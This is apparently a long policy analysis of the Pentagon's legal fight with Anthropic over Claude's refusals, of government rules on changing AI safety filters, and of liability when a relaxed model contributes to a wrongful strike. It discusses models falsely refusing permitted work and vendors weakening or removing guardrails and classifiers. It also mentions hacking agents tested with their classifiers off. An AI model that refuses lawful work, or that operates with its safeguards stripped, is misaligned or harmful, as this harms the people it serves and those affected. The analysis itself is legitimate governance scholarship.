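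Katsas's phrase "fail to engage" could describe either of two situations. If Claude were asked to fire without human approval, its refusal would follow from a limit Anthropic had announced. If a person had approved each shot, it would be a false refusal. The second situation supports the reliability argument much better, but the public dispute was almost entirely about the first.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic had trained its red lines into the Pentagon's model. Lin wrote in the order that the limits in the department's usage policy are purely contractual and that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contracts through training. Both could be right if Lin meant models already in service and Katsas meant models still to be trained. In that case, the majority was worried about something Anthropic could do but had not necessarily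 done.

### Can anyone predict what a model will refuse?

Neither side can do this precisely. In the test by FitzGerald and colleagues, the public Claude Opus 4.5 refused many of the veterans' questions, and presumably few of the questions it refused concerned mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that the Pentagon's own testing of Claude was inadequate. Such tests should catch common refusals but could easily miss rare ones. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, a 500-prompt test has about a 61% chance of finding no wrong refusals. A unit that then sent the model 20,000 requests would see about 20. Those refusals might also cluster in an unusual situation that the testers had not thought of, and that situation could be critical in a war.

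This is the best reason to doubt that disclosure solves the problem, but it doesn't justify singling out Anthropic. OpenAI's public models answered far fewer of the veterans' questions than Claude Opus 4.5 did. If OpenAI controls its safety stack on the classified cloud, as it says it does, it has more power over a deployed model than Anthropic had. An official who applied the majority's reasoning consistently would have to ask whether the replacement is also a risk.

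The Pentagon could fairly answer that it has less reason to expect OpenAI than Anthropic to use its control against lawful operations, because OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's contract terms and Anthropic did not. But a cooperative vendor's model can still produce false refusals.

### Would it have been enough to stop buying?

Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. Lin thought ordinary procurement powers would have dealt with any real concern, and she found no sign that Hegseth had considered them. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's conclusion that an immediate designation was the only reasonable option, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports.

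The government's best point is that even if the Pentagon cancels its own agreement with Anthropic, Claude may still be inside a product that another company sells to the military. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo and that existing rules already limit subcontracts with excluded companies. The rule she cited as an example supports her reply less than it seems to. It covers subcontracts above $45,000 with companies that the government has barred, suspended or proposed to bar, but it exempts commercial off-the-shelf items. Anthropic had not been barred, and the standard version of Claude might count as off-the-shelf.

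Still, the Pentagon could have used clauses in particular contracts to bar Claude from particular systems. That would have taken more work than a single designation, and some contractors might have missed a hidden use of Claude. But it would have fit the problem better, since a model that is unsuitable for missile defence may be suitable for a contractor's payroll software.

### Findings of fact and deference

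The courts were reviewing different decisions under different laws. Lin's factual statements mostly describe evidence the government did not contest. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for its conclusion, which is easier to show than that the conclusion was correct. The majority wrote that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

| Claim | What it rests on | What remains open |
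|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot reach or alter Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it | Undisputed evidence in California; the government dropped its contrary claim in Washington | What Anthropic might train into a later version |
| Claude declined tasks set by government users | Accepted by both courts; Lin's order describes only the CDC case | How often this happened, and whether a military version ever did it |
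| A defence system using Claude might fail to engage | A Pentagon prediction that the appeals court found reasonable | How likely it is, and whether other vendors' models are any better |
| The government punished Anthropic for its speech | Lin's conclusion from undisputed evidence; the appeals court rejected the same charge against the other designation | Which view would survive further appeals |
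| No milder measure would have worked | Hegseth's judgment, which the appeals court accepted and Lin did not | Whether contract clauses would have been enough |

### What remains in force

Lin's judgment removed the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. She also ruled against orders by eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, to stop using Anthropic's products, and refused the government's request for a seven-day delay, according to MeriTalk. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the designation under the 2018 law in place, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. A contractor may therefore use Claude in work for a supermarket chain but not on an Air Force radar contract.

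Neither case had clearly ended by mid-November. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", and that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's decisions on advance notice.

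On 10 November, a Trump-aligned think tank filed a brief against rehearing that cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Those warnings also apply to other companies' models, so they are a poor reason to exclude only Anthropic. The government filed its opposition on 18 November, which suggests that the two sides had not settled by then. It said the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is plausible if the ruling depends on Anthropic's history of refusals and its contract dispute. But if training a model to decline some tasks is enough to count as manipulating it, the ruling covers every vendor whose model has replaced Claude.

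## What rules limit changes to the filters?

Most rules on military AI limit how armed forces may use a system, and very few limit what a vendor or a Pentagon office may change inside it. Of the two American rules that come close to limiting such changes, one requires retesting when a weapon system changes, and the other requires some vendors to report weakened guardrails. The executive branch wrote both and can rewrite them without Congress.

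| Rule | What it governs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Use and testing of weapon systems, including tests after a change | The Pentagon |
| Joint targeting doctrine | Use | The Pentagon |
| Hegseth's "any lawful use" order | Contract terms about use | The defence secretary |
| AI clause of the General Services Administration (GSA) | Handling of data, the government's right to test, notice of weakened guardrails | GSA |
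| Defence authorisation acts | Mainly reports to Congress and the assessment of models | Congress, with the president's signature or over his veto |
| EU AI Act | Sale and use of AI, except for purely military systems | The European Parliament and member states |

### Human judgment under Directive 3000.09

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

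That phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the standard does not require constant control of a weapon, but the people who authorise and operate it must follow the laws of war, safety rules and military doctrine. In 2016 American diplomats at the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a targeting cell may have days to study a building. This is a sensible reason for a flexible standard, but the flexibility also makes violations hard to prove.

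The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, explains that anyone who wants to develop one must either pass a rigorous senior review or qualify for an exemption. The review applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three of the department's most senior officials must approve such a weapon before development, and a slightly different group of three must do so before it enters service. The exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

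Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and pointed out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. Cyber weapons are also exempt, so the directive would not require a senior review before a military unit fielded a hacking agent like the ones AISI tested with their classifiers off.

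### Does a model that ranks targets need senior review?

The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and it lets software in such a weapon identify and prioritise targets. A language model that only sorted 200 possible targets by importance, leaving an officer to choose which to strike, would therefore not need senior review, even if it were part of the weapon.

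The directive covers weapon systems, so it might not apply to a model in separate planning software. Just Security finds it unclear how the policy classifies AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders, and warns that autonomy may increasingly lie in the network that connects weapons. An officer who approved the model's first choice every time would still count as selecting the targets. Whether the officer exercised "appropriate" judgment would depend on how much they knew and how long they had to decide.

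The directive also has the best existing rule on changes. After a weapon system passes its operational tests, developers must test any later change to make sure critical safety features still work. A large enough change to the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon can also require a new senior review. If a language model were built into a missile battery, retraining it to refuse less would very probably count as a change that needs testing. But the known military uses of commercial models, such as writing operations orders and identifying targets for Central Command, seem to be in planning and intelligence software, where the retesting rule probably doesn't apply.

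### Changes the public may not see

NSPM-11, President Trump's national-security memorandum on AI, became public in early June 2026. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) describes its general aim as faster adoption. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but that deadline passed in early September and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the armed services committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress should learn of a revision, but only after it has happened.

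The Pentagon has already changed a related rule, its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, without telling the public. It approved the new doctrine in April, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, and the document is unclassified but unpublished. It describes an expected move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

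These passages come from a chapter about the future, so they don't authorise such systems today. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Still, if a vendor's contract limits depend on "Department policy", that policy could change before anyone outside the government knows.

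### The clause that would have barred refusals

Much of the federal government buys through contracts that GSA negotiates. In March 2026 GSA circulated a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that went further than Hegseth's order. It gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and stated that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

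The next sentence of the draft removed much of the ban's effect, because vendors would not have had to retrain a model or alter its parameters. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes the ban as a limit on filters that act while the model is in use and go beyond what the law requires. A vendor would probably have had to switch off classifiers that enforced its own policy, but could have kept trained refusals. Gemini's refusals in the veterans' test seemed to come mostly from training, so a soldier who asked those questions might have noticed little difference.

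The draft's "eyes off" rule would also have restricted review by the vendor's staff. People could have read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and the vendor would have had to log each access. This would have protected sensitive data but made misuse harder for the vendor to find. GSA would have weakened two layers of safeguards outside the model and left the model's own refusals in place.

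The draft did not name the Pentagon, but it defined the government as every entity entitled to buy through GSA, which appears to include military offices that do so. The clause would have applied to an Air Force office's order for a chatbot from a GSA catalogue, but not to the agreements the Pentagon negotiated directly with OpenAI and Google.

GSA dropped the ban on refusals in its June revision, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. It also replaced the broad licence with one limited to each contract's purposes, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Industry had objected strongly to the March version, though its complaints went well beyond refusals to other terms, including a ban on all foreign AI components.

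### What GSA adopted instead

The final clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its codified procurement rules immediately. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which would include public comment.

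Neither *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, also from Wiley, nor Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) lists restoring the ban on refusals among the changes. The clause still overrides a vendor's commercial terms where the two conflict. But without the "any lawful" licence, a vendor's rule against designing weapons would not obviously conflict with the clause.

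Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that one provision requires a vendor to notify the government within seven days of a material change that significantly weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes answers less truthful. An office would then know to check its model again. However, an office that had asked for the change itself would learn nothing new from the notice, and the rule does not require the notice to go to an inspector or to Congress.

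A vendor that made its model refuse more would have to report the change only if the new refusals counted as worse performance, even though unexpected refusals are what Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complains about. The government may run automated tests for safety and truthfulness but is not required to, and it can suspend a model at any time. MeriTalk reports that vendors must disclose whether they modified a model at a foreign government's request. The published summaries describe no similar requirement for changes that an American agency requests.

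### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly asked for information. It requires notice of changes to Directive 3000.09 and, under the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the same act, it is US policy that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing AI models.

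Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive testing rules that the Pentagon made for itself, but it cannot waive these requirements, because they are set by statute. If the assessment framework covered adjusted models, the board could not cancel the assessments to deploy a new model within 30 days. The framework's value will depend on what the Pentagon writes into it, including whether a changed filter requires a new assessment.

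In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. The bill, which has not become law, would forbid the Pentagon to let AI kill without human authorisation, launch nuclear weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Limits of this kind are most likely to pass as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, because Congress passes such an act every year while most single-issue bills never reach a vote. Congress usually finishes the act in December, after the House and Senate reconcile their versions, and a provision that only one chamber supports can easily be dropped at that stage.

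### The EU's military exemption

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used, "with or without modification", exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Changing a safety filter is a modification, so a European defence ministry could ask a vendor to remove refusals without bringing the system under the Act. The exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries. The Act's preamble justifies it partly on the grounds that member states are responsible for their own national security, and partly on the grounds that international law is a better framework for regulating the use of force.

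The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If the ministry lent its adjusted model to the border police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use. The Act also applies to a product that a vendor offers for both military and civilian purposes. The exemption refers to AI systems, but the Act also places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. A vendor that sells a military version still has those duties for its public model. It is less clear how they would apply to an adjusted version that exists only on a ministry's servers.

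The Act therefore provides no ready template for regulating military filters. European governments could still write national rules for their own armed forces, and those that buy American models may need to.

### Writing the red lines into law

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic want the United States to ban some autonomous weapons in national law and to work for a treaty. A law would address the concerns of both Michael, who argues that Congress rather than a company should set the limits, and Anthropic, which doubts that existing law sets enough of them. The Pentagon could not change a statute by revising a policy, and no vendor would lose business to a competitor that demanded fewer limits.

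The hardest part is deciding what to ban. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. Nobody has approved the individual tanks as targets, so it is unclear whether the drones may search for them. A strict law might forbid a reasonable attack, while a loose one might let the drones hunt anything that resembles a tank.

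A ban on domestic mass surveillance looks easier to write, since the Pentagon has already accepted some wording in its agreement with OpenAI and says it does not want to conduct such surveillance. But either ban would govern only what the military does, so a vendor could still lawfully supply a model that answers every request. Enforcement on a classified network would also depend on somebody noticing when a user broke the law.

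### Testing after every change

A rule requiring tests after a filter change would address the model's behaviour more directly. The experiments with EdgeRunner 20B support such a rule, because a buyer who saw only the new refusal rate would have missed the loss of accuracy.

The main objections to testing are cost and delay. Detecting an increase in rare misconduct from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs of each version, as calculated earlier. If each run lasted four hours, two versions would need 18,400 hours. But 100 copies running at once would finish in less than eight days, within Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. The tests would also need computing power and people to check the results, and classified networks may be short of both.

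The rule could also require different tests for small and large changes. For a looser classifier threshold, testers could replay a fixed set of legitimate and forbidden requests. Retraining would need the full tests because it can affect unrelated behaviour. The Pentagon has a similar rule for counter-drone weapons. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Such a rule for language models would need to list filter changes as material, because otherwise an office in a hurry could decide that they were not.

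### A record that inspectors can read

Keeping a record of changes, which could stay classified, would take less work. For each change, the record could list the layer, the old and new settings, who requested it, who approved it and the test results. Investigators could then find out whether a harmful answer came from the vendor's standard model or from a change the customer had requested.

Since 8 September, the Pentagon has required its software teams to keep a narrower record, listing the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Adding filter settings to a list like this, and extending it to chatbots and planning tools, would not be a large administrative step.

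A record prevents nothing by itself, though. The defence secretary can block some of the inspector general's audits, so Congress would probably need to give the inspectors access by law. A spy who obtained the record could learn which requests get through. The record would also be much more informative for some layers than for others. An inspector could easily understand "threshold raised from medium to high", but could learn very little about what a model will now do from "model retrained on 40,000 examples". For retraining, the record would be useful mainly if it included test results, so it makes more sense alongside a testing rule than in place of one.

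### Leaving the matter to contracts

Unlike a general rule, a contract can be adapted to each use. A hospital ship, a missile-defence unit and a payroll office need different filters, and the vendor and the customer know more about the product than Congress does. GSA's March draft would have forbidden policy-based refusals by default, whatever the work, but even it would have let an agency and a vendor agree on different terms for a particular order.

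This approach protects only the interests of the two parties who sign the contract. An American whose location data a model analyses, or a family living next to a target, has no say in the contract and usually can't read it. The vendor may not protect them either, because it wants the sale and now knows that the Pentagon can respond to unwelcome limits by designating it a supply-chain risk. Contracts seem adequate for settling which radar questions a model should answer, because a customer who gets bad service will complain. They are much less reliable for mass surveillance, where the people harmed may never learn that a model was involved.

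## Who is accountable for what an adjusted model does?

Suppose the Pentagon asks a vendor to relax the filter that makes its model refuse to identify military targets, and the vendor agrees. Months later, an intelligence analyst gives the adjusted model some satellite images and old reports and asks where the enemy's air-defence commanders work. The model names a building with antennas on its roof. The analyst adds the building to a target list, and a commander orders a strike that kills 14 employees of a water company, which used the antennas to control its pumps.

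The standard model would probably have refused to answer the question, so the change to the filter helped cause the deaths. But the filter was meant to stop the public from choosing targets, and it never checked whether a building was military. The mistake could have come from an out-of-date report, from the model misreading the images, or from the adjustment making the model less accurate.

If the strike broke the law of war, the United States is responsible for it, whatever caused the mistake. The analyst and the commander would probably face punishment only if they had been careless or worse. The vendor's liability under American law depends largely on what the government ordered and what the vendor had told it. The employees' families would struggle to win compensation from any of them.

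### The school in Minab

A real strike in February 2026 went wrong in a similar way. Two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The account relies on unnamed officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon investigation.

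The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the US targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. One analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to flag stale intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

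The public accounts don't mention any change to a model's safety filters, so the Minab strike is evidence about how responsibility is divided, not about the effects of an adjustment. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the accounts also don't establish that an AI system chose the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack.

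### The vendor and the office that asked

In the water-company case, the vendor knew how it had changed the model and what its own tests showed, but it knew nothing about the building. It could have refused the request, made a narrower change, or measured whether the adjusted model read images less accurately than before.

The Pentagon office that made the request knew why it wanted fewer refusals, and it could have asked for those measurements. The department's testers could have kept the model out of service. However, the retesting rule in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons probably doesn't cover planning software. The Pentagon's lawyers review new weapons before the department buys them, but a chatbot that helps an analyst read reports probably doesn't count as a weapon in that review. An official could therefore approve the change without breaking a clear rule, even if nobody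 had tested how it affected accuracy.

### The analyst

The analyst knew the question, the sources and the answer, and could have compared the building with newer images or civilian records. But the analyst may not have known that anyone had changed the filter. A user who remembers the model refusing doubtful requests might take an answer as a sign that the request had passed some check. That inference no longer holds once the vendor relaxes the filter, so somebody needs to tell users about the change.

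Minab shows how easily such a misunderstanding can arise. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data in Maven. They added that staff who use such tools often understand them differently from what the contract says.

American military law can punish a service member for neglecting a duty, even through simple carelessness. If the analyst's orders required a check against recent images and the analyst skipped it, that might be enough for punishment. If the orders did not cover the model, or the unit routinely accepted its answers, the blame would shift towards whoever wrote the orders or ran the unit. The families could not easily sue the analyst in an American court, because federal law generally makes the government the defendant when an employee is sued over official work.

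### The commander and the duty to take precautions

Under the customary laws of war, an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, as Human Rights Watch explains in its account of the Minab strike. The force must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The people who plan an attack and the commander who orders it share these duties, and they can't pass them to a software company.

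"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. Planners preparing the first day of a war can check far more than a ship's crew facing an incoming missile. Lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, so an honest mistake after proper checks does not break the law, even if it kills civilians.

Adjusting the model affects what counts as a proper check. If the commander has read a test report showing that the adjusted model misidentifies buildings more often, a strike that relied on the model alone would be much harder to defend. If the report never left the procurement office, the commander has a better defence, but the Pentagon as a whole has a worse one, because it had information that could have prevented the deaths and did not pass it on.

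The speed of targeting also matters. The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Suppose a planning staff uses a model to prepare 1,000 targets, and 1% of them are wrong, all ten being civilian buildings. An independent check that catches 80% of the errors would leave two. If the adjusted model's error rate is 2%, the same check would leave four, and if the staff drops the check to save time, all 20 would remain.

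The military had also lost some of the staff who might have used the saved time for checking. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and it's unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

Toh and Ayoub warn in *The Business of Military AI* (2026) that commanders may defer too readily to a system's recommendations, even though they are supposed to confirm its targets independently. A commander who approves every target in a few seconds is formally in control but may not be verifying anything. Michael's argument that officials should control military AI assumes that they check the system's targets before approving them.

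### Command responsibility

Command responsibility is a separate rule under which a superior can be criminally liable for subordinates' crimes, generally if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It fits the water-company case poorly, though people sometimes suggest it as an answer to AI mistakes. The commander gave the order personally, so the main issue is the commander's own conduct. The model is not a subordinate who can commit a crime, and if the analyst made an honest mistake, there is no crime by the analyst for a superior to answer for.

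The rule could apply in a different version of the case, where a general learned that a targeting cell was knowingly sending unverified buildings for attack and let it continue. The general might then be liable for the resulting crimes, and a report on the adjusted model's errors could be important evidence of what the general knew. But a war crime generally requires intent, or at least conscious disregard for civilians, which is hard to prove about people who each trusted somebody else's check.

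### The state

A state can be held responsible even if no guilty individual is identified. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state that breaks the rules of land warfare is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. The modern law of state responsibility is similar and covers official acts even when the officials exceeded their orders. The United States could not escape responsibility by arguing that a private company had altered the model, because its own armed forces chose to use the model and fired the missile.

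A UN fact-finding mission applied these rules to Minab in September 2026. It found "reasonable grounds" to conclude that the United States had committed a war crime there, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to hold the United States directly responsible for the attack, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would use, and the report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

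A state that is responsible owes reparation, usually to the other state, and an international court can order it to pay only if the court has jurisdiction. The United States has sometimes paid the families of dead civilians without admitting fault. The families in the water company example might receive such a payment, but they could not demand it as a right in an American court.

The military that carried out a strike is usually the first to investigate it. Channels TV's *UN Demands ‘Justice’ After Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that after the Minab school strike, the UN's human rights chief said "the onus is on those who carried out the attack" to investigate promptly, impartially, transparently and thoroughly. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In late September, almost seven months later, the US government had still not publicly accepted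 responsibility.

### The government contractor defence

The families might sue the vendor instead, arguing that it designed a dangerous product. The vendor's best-known defence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. According to his father's lawsuit, the escape hatch opened outwards, so the water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded the father $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

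The Supreme Court, divided five to four, held that state law could not make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions were met:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the United States did not.

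Justice Antonin Scalia based the defence on the government's own immunity. Federal law prevents people from suing the government over officials' policy judgments, including how to balance a weapon's safety against its effectiveness in combat. If people could sue the manufacturer over the same judgment, the manufacturer would raise its prices and the government would pay. The specification and conformity conditions ensure that an official considered the disputed feature. The Court added the warning condition because a contractor might otherwise hide a risk to protect the sale.

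The defence also covers suits by civilians. The Court gave the example of people who live near an air base and sue the maker of a fighter jet over its noise. It doesn't cover everything the government buys, however. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, nobody can say that the government cared which way the hatches opened.

Justice William Brennan, who dissented, thought the approval might amount to "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who lacked the expertise to spot the defect. His worry seems even more relevant to a retrained model, because nobody can tell from its parameters which buildings it will misidentify, whereas an engineer can see from a drawing which way a hatch opens. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon gets the data it needs to monitor the proprietary systems it buys.

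### Is "adjust the filters" a precise specification?

No court seems to have applied *Boyle* to a language model, and lower courts have disagreed about how precise a specification must be. How far the law on defective products applies to software is also unsettled. The table gives a plausible reading of five possible requests.

| What the government asks for | What it has approved |
|---|---|
| "Adjust the filters" | Very little, because the vendor chooses the layer, the method and the extent |
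| "Minimal refusal rates" | A general aim, with no number or method |
| Answers to 95% of an attached list of 2,000 questions | The answer rate, but not the retraining method or the accuracy |
| One named filter switched off for one office | The missing filter, but not the model's mistakes |
| An agreed retraining method, with an accuracy loss of up to 2% | The method and a loss within that limit |

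An instruction to "adjust the filters" resembles another of the Court's examples, in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not its design. State law can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer can obey both the law and the contract. Similarly, a vendor told only to reduce refusals could have chosen a method that kept the model accurate.

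The Pentagon wouldn't have to write the specification itself. In *Boyle*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a stricter test because it did not want to discourage contractors from helping with designs. Under that test, a contractor that had more than minimal involvement in the design would have had to warn the government of the risks, tell it about known alternatives and get clear permission to proceed. A vendor could therefore draft a detailed plan for changing the filter, get an official to review and approve it, and rely on that approval later.

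Even a detailed specification may not cover the mistake a model makes. The government approved a model that answers questions about military sites, but did not ask for one that misidentifies a water company as a command post. The vendor would argue that some errors are unavoidable in the design the government chose. The families would argue that the contract required useful answers, so a wrong answer did not conform to it. Including a tested error rate in the specification would help settle this, because a court could check whether the model had stayed within that rate.

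A vendor's public promises of control can weaken its defence that the government ordered its filter settings. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack and denies ever agreeing to minimal refusal rates. If both statements are true, it would struggle to use that defence. Google reportedly has to help adjust filters on request and can't veto lawful operations, so it could more easily blame the government for a particular change. A vendor that keeps more control over its filters to prevent harm may therefore be easier to sue.

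### What must the vendor disclose?

The warning condition covers dangers the supplier actually knew about. If the supplier's tests showed that the adjusted model misidentified buildings more often, the supplier would have to tell the government or lose the defence. The same should apply if the supplier found that the model had stopped flagging when it lacked information, or had begun to take actions outside its orders. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" would probably not be enough, since the government already knows that and the notice isn't specific to the change.

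A useful warning would also have to be specific. An air-transport office could not have learned from an average score that the performance of FitzGerald and colleagues' edited model had dropped sharply on the C-130 test.

The Court meant this condition to stop contractors from hiding risks, but a vendor that never tests its adjusted model has no results to hide. As far as this condition goes, a vendor could therefore be legally safer not testing. A contract could close this gap by requiring particular tests, because a vendor that skipped them would have broken the contract and might lose the defence.

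A vendor could also warn the United States without warning anyone who uses the model. It could send its results to a contracting officer who files them, so that the analyst and the commander never see them. The vendor might have done enough legally, but the warning would be of little practical use, like the 2019 note about the school in Minab.

### Suits over combat after *Hencely*

Until recently, a vendor could also have argued that a suit over a wartime strike was barred because it arose from combat. Several appeals courts had extended protection similar to the government's combat immunity to contractors working under military command. The government still has that immunity, and its general waiver of immunity doesn't cover injuries that happen abroad.

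The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) rejected this extension by six votes to three. A Taliban operative employed at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had killed five people with a bomb he built there. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered brain injuries after confronting him, sued the contractor Fluor for supervising the operative badly. The Army had found that Fluor violated the Army's instructions. The Court held that federal law did not block the suit, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained about.

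Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do "the very thing" that the suit is about. He took a similar view of an older defence, from a 1940 case. A contractor building dikes on the Missouri River for the government had washed away part of somebody's land, and it escaped liability because it had carried out a valid government order. A vendor that switched off exactly the filter the Pentagon named would have a good argument under both cases, but a vendor that damaged the model's accuracy through careless retraining would not.

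The decision also affects vendors that run their models as a service. If OpenAI operates its own classifiers and an engineer carelessly misconfigures one, the mistake looks more like Fluor's poor supervision than like an approved helicopter design. In 2008, the Pentagon told contractors not to expect the government's sovereignty to protect them from liability to third parties "for their own actions."

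The families would still face serious obstacles:

- The government can invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court, and a judge may dismiss a case that can't continue without it.
- A court may decline to judge a decision that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress.
- The law of the country where the strike happened might apply, and the families would have to prove that the change to the model caused the deaths.

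Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in *Hencely*, feared that such trials would put military decisions before a jury. The water-company case supports his concern. The vendor would naturally argue that the analyst should have checked the building and the commander should have waited, and its lawyers would want to question both and see the intelligence reports. The majority's best answer is that Congress can choose to protect contractors. It has already done so for contractors in atomic weapons testing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes.

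### Termination comes too late

The only remedy OpenAI names if the government breaks their contract is that "we could terminate it". Termination would be no use in the water-company case, because the government probably hasn't broken the contract. OpenAI's published terms allow lawful targeting and don't list mistaken strikes among the excluded uses. Even if the strike was unlawful, OpenAI would have to find out that its model had been involved before it could terminate the contract.

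In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, argues that termination is a poor remedy even for a clear breach, because it comes after the forbidden use has happened and means withdrawing the technology entirely. If the deal is an other transaction agreement, the ordinary law on contract disputes doesn't apply, and the vendor has only the procedures it negotiated. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had tried to withdraw Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it in service until a replacement was available.

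Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be OpenAI's most meaningful protection, because a filter can stop a use before it happens. In the water-company case, the vendor agreed to weaken that protection. Either way, the families are not parties to the contract, and terminating it would not compensate them.

### Should the government answer alone?

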